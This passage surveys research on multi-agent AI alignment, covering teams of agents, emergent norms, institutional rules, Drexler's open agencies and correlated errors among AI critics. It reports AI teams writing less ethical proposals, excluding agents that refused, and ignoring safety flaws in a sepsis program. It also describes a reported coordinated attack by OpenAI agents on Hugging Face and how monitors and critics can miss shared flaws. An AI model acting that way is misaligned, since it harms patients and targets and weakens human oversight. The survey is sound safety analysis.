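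The bakers' agents fail because they work for people with conflicting interests. Agents that all work for the same person can still fail if they lose or distort information as they pass it on, or if their interactions produce norms that none of them started with.

### Teams that lose sight of the whole task

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 jobs to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Ten of the jobs asked for a business proposal, and each was based on a real case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. In one, the client wanted to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending. An AI model graded each proposal on its business value and on how well it followed principles adapted from Claude's constitution.

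The teams' proposals generally had more business value and lower ethics scores than single agents' proposals. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human graders who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found a gap.

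Refusals were rarer in teams partly because, when some agents declined to take part, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal without them.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such gaps. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Even treating only those 27, at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73, at $500 each, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

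Each team had a project manager and eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two weaker models. But on another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, so an operator could not have predicted the gap from a model's capability or from its results on one task.

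Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe, and when they did notice a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Developers often want agents to stay within their assignments, but here doing so left no agent looking after the patients. The researchers tried several fixes on the sepsis task.

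| Change to the team | Did it close the gap? |
|---|---|
| Agents review each piece of work, with or without a focus on safety | No |
| Every coder takes responsibility for the safety of the whole program | No |
| All agents share a group chat | Partly, with two models |
| The manager writes a safety document before assigning work | A little, inconsistently |
| One coder becomes safety lead and can change any file | Yes with three of five models, less reliably with the others |
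| Safety document and safety lead together | Yes |

Making one agent responsible therefore worked much better than making everyone responsible. The comparison treats a single agent's choice between the two goals as the aligned one. That assumption is easy to defend when a missed case is fatal, but would be harder in an ordinary business trade-off.

### Norms that no member started with

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used the naming game to study how norms form. Most groups had 24 agents. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five interactions but didn't know they belonged to a larger group. With all four models tested, groups settled on a single letter.

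Some letters won more often than others, even when agents had no initial preference. In one test, Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M. On their first turn they picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third turn they picked it 56.3% of the time, and groups tended to adopt M.

The bias came from how agents reacted to a mixed history. If an agent played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, it picked M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it picked Q only 45% of the time. Ashery and colleagues describe this as collective bias without individual bias, which is true of the agents' first choices. But each agent reacts unevenly on its own, and a tester could find this by giving one agent an invented history. Testing agents alone may therefore reveal more than the experiment first suggests, if the tests include the situations a group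 would create. With more options and longer memories, there would soon be too many histories to test them all.

Critics objected that the models might have learned about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) agrees that more work is needed and points to further preliminary results. Knowing the game could explain why the agents reach agreement, but it doesn't easily explain why they favour M.

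The researchers also tested how many agents it takes to overturn a convention. Once a group had settled on a letter, they added agents that always used the other one. The share of such agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. One set of Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. A similar experiment with people had found a tipping point of about 25%, so the human figure is a poor guide to how many compromised agents a system can tolerate.

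Discussion can also change moral judgements. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) gave six models dilemmas such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model rated how acceptable the act was from 1 to 7, both alone and after discussing it with one or two copies of itself. When the harm was direct, being in a group multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. When the harm was indirect, as in flipping a switch, the ratings didn't change significantly. All six models shifted towards accepting direct harm, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

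Human groups shift in the same direction, and a recent study found that this is because they pay more attention to consequences. Some philosophers would call the shift an improvement, since it gives more weight to the five people saved. That defence doesn't apply to every model, because groups of Llama 3.3 agents also became more accepting of some choices with the worst overall outcome. A developer who had approved the model's answers in isolation would not have foreseen this change, just as they would not have foreseen the rightward drift of some agent communities discussing politics.

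In the July 2026 OpenAI incident, hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI was testing the agents without the safeguards it uses for its public models, so the incident isn't a clean example of aligned agents forming a misaligned group.

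The experiments have a similar limitation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment does not carry over from members to groups, but acknowledges that none of the studies it cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies do support the narrower claim that a model's good behaviour when it acts alone is weak evidence of how a team of its copies will behave.

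### Can rules for the group repair the gap?

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compared better rules with a more capable model as ways of improving a group. The experiments covered four points at which a group can lose or misuse information. In the table, the small model is a version of Llama with 8 billion weights and the large one has 70 billion.

| Where the group fails | Rule tested | Result |
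|---|---|---|
| Evidence doesn't reach the agent that decides | Divide the clues among agents and pool their checked reports | Small model with the rule beat large model without it by 58 points |
| The group believes false or repeated claims | Check each report against the original record | Small model with the rule beat large model without it by 68 points |
| Information goes out of date, or agents lie | Audit 10% of reports | Accuracy rose from 27% to 54% in a simulation |
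| The final agent can't easily use the evidence | Present the same passages as a structured record instead of an ordered list | Accuracy fell by 7 points |

The first experiment used a puzzle with 12 possible answers and 16 clues. When three agents saw two clues each, the group was right 26% of the time. When four agents saw four different clues each, which covered all 16, the group was always right. A more capable model can reason better about the clues it has, but it can't use clues it doesn't receive.

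Han also ran versions in which a rule kept its procedure but lost the information it depended on. In the simulation, for example, audits achieved nothing when they couldn't distinguish false reports from true ones, however severe the penalty. This is good evidence that the rules worked for the stated reason and not merely because they made the agents do more work.

Rules stopped helping when a model could do the same job without them. In three further tests, the final agent could in principle work out which information was current, whose expertise to trust and which reports to believe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the rules, while DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot. As models improve, developers will probably need fewer rules that only organise information, but rules that bring in missing evidence should stay useful for longer.

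The evidence on lying is the weakest. The agents that lied were simple simulated ones, and when Han gave real language models a chance to misreport, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions. So we don't know whether audits would deter a language model that would otherwise lie. The goal in these experiments was a correct answer or an honest report, so the rules that helped would not settle a conflict like the one between Ada and Ben.

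*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a society with more conflict. Its 17 agents included citizens, legislators from four parties and a prime minister, and many had traumatic histories and hidden agendas. Over ten legislative sessions, they faced a budget crisis and a water shortage. A program scanned their speeches and bills for signs of attempts to entrench their own power, such as proposals to silence the opposition, and combined these signs into an index.

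| Institutions | Power-preservation index | Policies enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Weak charter, free debate | 1.85 | 2 |
| Strong charter, free debate | 0.92 | 6 |
| Strong charter, AI mediator | 0.45 | 9 |

These differences are large, but the index mainly measures language. The strong charter added principles to the legislators' and executive's own instructions, including one on protecting minority participation. Agents with that instruction would probably propose silencing the opposition less often, even if they were no less self-serving. The charter changed the members as well as the group's rules. The main results don't include a mediator without the strong charter, so they don't show what mediation achieves alone. The researchers acknowledge that they ran few simulations of each design.

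No single group structure is likely to suit every task. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1.7 million simulations on 30 mathematical problems. The agents were standard optimisation programs, not language models. Specialists could take account of few other agents' actions, and generalists of many. Groups of generalists did better when agents had to coordinate their actions, while specialists with a few generalists as mediators did better when agents had to balance competing objectives.

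The best structure also depended on how far each agent could search at each step. With a wide search, agents that ignored one another did 6.7% better than fully connected ones, but with a very narrow search, the fully connected groups did 7.3% better. In between, unconnected agents found better solutions but took 76 steps instead of 59. The simulations don't include persuasion, dishonesty or human values, so they are more useful for suggesting designs to test than for choosing one.

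### Open agencies

Eric Drexler, writing at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a structure for large projects called an "open agency". Several AI models propose competing plans, and others criticise and compare these plans. People then choose a plan, and *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks* describes choice as "a human function". Further systems carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while monitors report problems so that people can revise it. The proposal separates roles, but one model could fill every AI role under different instructions.

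If the town committee used an open agency to build its clinic, one system might propose a large building by the river and another a smaller one on a hill. A critic might point out that the river floods. The committee would then choose, and could stop the work after the first stage if the costs rose.

Drexler's case for readability is that a model has to pass its plan to other systems, which must be able to act on it. The plan therefore has to specify concrete actions, and people can reject a plan that comes with a poor explanation. A single agent that both plans and acts might hold its plan only in its activations. Drexler accepts that models may exchange messages people can't read while they develop proposals, because people need to understand the proposal more than the process behind it.

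A readable plan can still be deceptive. In a comment on *Notes on AI for complex, consequential problems*, the post that introduced the proposal, one reader argues that researchers would therefore also have to examine the activations behind a plan. The reader also points out that researchers who understand every component must still understand the whole system, which could drift in a bad direction even if every component were aligned.

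The need for speed limits where an open agency could work. Drexler concedes that single agents may be better for narrow tasks that require quick decisions, such as driving. Even for slower work, a person choosing between finished plans controls very little of their content. Another reader estimates that picking one plan out of four billion conveys only 32 bits of information, equivalent to answering 32 yes-or-no questions, whereas a serious plan contains thousands of bits. Picking one out of eight conveys three bits. People could convey more by giving feedback over many rounds, but that would take longer.

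Drexler expects the computing costs to be modest, since a new role may need only a new prompt, and checking work takes processor time instead of salaries. Human attention is harder to scale. Dividing the work may also weaken responsibility for the result, as it did in the sepsis teams, where reviewers failed to close the gap. An open agency would probably need someone responsible for the whole outcome, with the authority to stop the work.

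### Critics that share the planner's mistakes

An open agency also depends on critics that catch what planners miss. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that adversarial roles, varied training and limited communication make collusion between planners and critics unlikely. That would help, because the collusion probes tested so far miss many cases. But if a planner and a critic are copies of the same model, they can overlook the same flaw without colluding.

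The cost of shared mistakes is easiest to calculate for forecasts. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate, their errors average out to zero, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of their forecasts then has an expected squared error equal to one forecaster's multiplied by

(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The usual range for people is 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging forecasts from three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would cut the expected squared error by 53%, but averaging forecasts from three models with a correlation of 0.77 would cut it by only 15%. Adding more such models could never bring the cut above 23%.

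Majority votes have the same weakness. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show that when voters share errors, there can be a minimum error rate that adding voters won't reduce. Using 174,384 votes by 28 models, they predicted committees' losses more accurately when they allowed for shared errors than when they treated the models as independent. A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

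Using different models reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or a basic design, which is a reason to mix suppliers. But it also found that accurate models made more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities grew. If that continues, AI critics may become less independent just as plans become too complex for people to check unaided.

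Developers could measure this problem by planting known flaws in plans and recording how often a critic misses flaws that the planner also misses. People probably make different mistakes from the models, which is a good reason to let people make the final choice. That advantage will shrink if they rely on the same model to explain their options.
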